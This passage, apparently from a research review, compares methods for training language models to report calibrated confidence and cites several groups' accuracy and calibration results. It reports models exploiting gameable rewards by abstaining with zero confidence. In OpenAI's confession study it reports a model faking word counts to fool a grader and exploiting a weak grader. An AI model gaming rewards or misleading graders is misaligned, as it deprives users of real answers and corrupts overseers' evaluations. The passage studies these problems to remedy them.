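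Tan and colleagues made another comparison, testing the RLCR reward on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without dividing by the standard deviation. The table collects the results from all four groups. Its figures for Big-Math and DeepMath are plain averages of Tan and colleagues' results on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Researchers | Model and questions | Correctness only | With confidence reward | Change |
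|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | −3.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
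| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | −0.7 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Big-Math | 67.7% | 67.1% | −0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath | 44.8% | 42.9% | −1.9 |

The losses of more than two points all come from one group of researchers, across three models and two kinds of task. Something in their training setup probably causes these losses, but the published details do not show what. The other results suggest a typical loss of between zero and two points. Most of them show a slight loss, so a small real loss is more likely than none.

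### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues order eight rewards from the most tolerant of overconfidence to the most tolerant of underconfidence. The first depends only on correctness, so it does not penalize overconfidence. The RLCR reward is in the middle. The last is the Brier-log hybrid, the safe reward from the earlier section on scoring rules, which has no upper limit on its penalty for confident errors.

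The table shows how much reward a model loses on average, under three of these rewards, when it has a 50% chance of being right and misstates that chance by 20 points. "Overconfidence-1000" comes closest to rewarding correctness alone.

| Reward | States 70% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

All three rewards are highest for a model that states 50% confidence. But Overconfidence-1000 penalizes errors in either direction so lightly that it provides little incentive to correct them. In tests on Big-Math, the model trained with it was only slightly less overconfident than the one trained on correctness alone, while the RLCR reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated confidence.

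Tan and colleagues also trained models on two of the gameable rewards from that section, the doubled Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty with a one-point bonus. The first makes giving up the better strategy when the chance of being right is below 50%, and the second when it is below about 65%. If models respond to these incentives, they should give up mainly on hard questions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and on the hardest part of DeepMath.

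| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 29.2% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled penalty removed about a sixth of the right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath, both gameable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a wrong answer, but these models would have been right nearly half the time if they had answered.

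Models did not always learn to exploit the loophole. On hard questions from Big-Math, the correctness-only model was right 32% of the time, well below the 50% threshold, yet the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy. A model can only learn to do this if it samples wrong answers with very low confidence, and perhaps it rarely did so there. A reward that seems harmless on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

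Reducing the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its original size solved the problem. Giving up is then the better option only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Accuracy stayed level with that of correctness-only training on all the datasets.

The Brier-log hybrid has the right optimum and a model cannot game it, but training with it can still lower accuracy. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on three of the four datasets. On DeepMath it fell by 13 to 20 points, depending on question difficulty. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under all their rewards as largely similar to correctness-only training, which is not true of the hybrid on DeepMath. The drop may be partly because the hybrid gives little reward for progress on hard questions. If a model with honest confidence raises its chance of being right from 10% to 20%, its expected reward rises by 0.016 under the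 hybrid, 0.03 under RLCR and 0.1 under correctness alone. But accuracy fell on the easier questions too, where the rewards differ less, so this is not a full explanation.

When developers reward "I don't know" directly, group scoring can also teach a model to give up on questions it could learn to answer with more training. Suppose "I don't know" earns 0.3 points and a wrong answer earns none. If none of the sampled answers to a question is right, only "I don't know" scores above the group average, so it becomes more common. The method in *UCPO* compares definite answers only with each other and uncertain answers only with each other, and it adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

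### Confidence values that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model samples. Wang and colleagues showed that models start out almost always stating high confidence, so training provides little signal about the confidence values they rarely state. They also examined how this affects RLCR in practice.

During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using only a few confidence values for each question. It seems to have corrected its average confidence by choosing among those values, without learning to match them to its chance of answering each question correctly. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on the MinervaMath mathematics problems than on those in MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

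The problem mainly slowed learning rather than preventing it. On the eight mathematics test sets, RLCR's final AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model and 0.73 for the model trained only on correctness. The RLCR model therefore learned more than the flat curve during training suggests.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Wang and colleagues then replace the confidence in each response with the midpoint between the model's accuracy on the question and that response's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong), the same mixture that DCPO uses. They pick equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be 0% or 100%. They train the model on the confidence figures in all the responses, but on the reasoning and answers only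 in the right ones. This gives the model examples of low confidence in wrong answers without training it to produce those answers.

| Method, mathematics test sets | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 |

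CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The gain for DCPO suggests that separating the answer tokens from the confidence tokens is not enough, because it does not make a model try new confidence values.

CalibSFT was less reliable on its own. Outside mathematics, this imitation training lowered AUROC from the untrained model's 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 0.71 with RLCR and 0.73 with DCPO.

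Damani and colleagues had tried a different warm-up before RLCR, with a worse result. They trained their model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an uncertainty analysis that DeepSeek-R1 had written. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, this version had the best calibration, and its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. But its accuracy on other kinds of question was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model.

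This loss is among the largest in any experiment with a safe reward, and both versions used the same reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that imitation made the model forget some of its earlier abilities. CalibSFT may have avoided this by using only the model's own text and leaving out wrong solutions, though the two experiments also started from different models. The way a developer prepares a model to state confidence can therefore slightly reduce its accuracy, even when learning to state confidence does no harm.

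### Rewarding a confession

A model can report on its answer in words instead of giving a probability. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession when asked for one after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

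In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

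OpenAI also had a weak, easily fooled model grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is easier than inventing a false one that convinces the grader.

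Self-reports improved here while answers got worse, which shows that a separate reward can keep the two from changing together. The result is weaker evidence about metacognitive access, because a model that takes a shortcut often has evidence of it in its own reasoning and answer, whereas a model that misremembers a date may have no sign of the error. Almost all the failed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized it had made a mistake. The training seems to have made the model more willing to report what it could already detect. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how confession training affected answer quality under a normal grader.

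### Separate rewards, tokens and weights

A severe trade-off appears when the reward favors giving up, and the model can lose most of its right answers. A developer can prevent this without separating the tokens, just by choosing a reward under which a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one.

With such a reward, training answers and confidence together usually lowers accuracy by less than two points, though the loss was three to five points in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Separating the tokens removed that larger loss. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, training the two together did not lower accuracy, and DCPO was 0.6 points less accurate than RLCR. Separating the tokens is therefore a sensible precaution, since it requires no extra model and little extra computation, but it is not always necessary.

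Another option is to train the answers first and the confidence afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, ReDoubt, which stops training the reasoning before it starts training the confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 and 65.6% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 64.2% accuracy for correctness-only training. This order is not enough on its own, however. Ma and colleagues describe continuing to train a correctness-only model with the Brier score as the only reward. Unless something keeps the answers fixed, the model can again earn a high reward by giving up and reporting near-zero confidence.

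Only separate weights guarantee that learning to judge answers leaves the answers unchanged. Damani and colleagues tried this approach by training a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On mathematics, it had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But running two models takes more compute, and the second model generalized less well to new kinds of question. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.58, while RLCR's was 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better partly because a single model can judge an answer with the same internal representations that produced it. If so, sharing weights helps a model judge its own answers, though learning to judge them could also make the answers worse.
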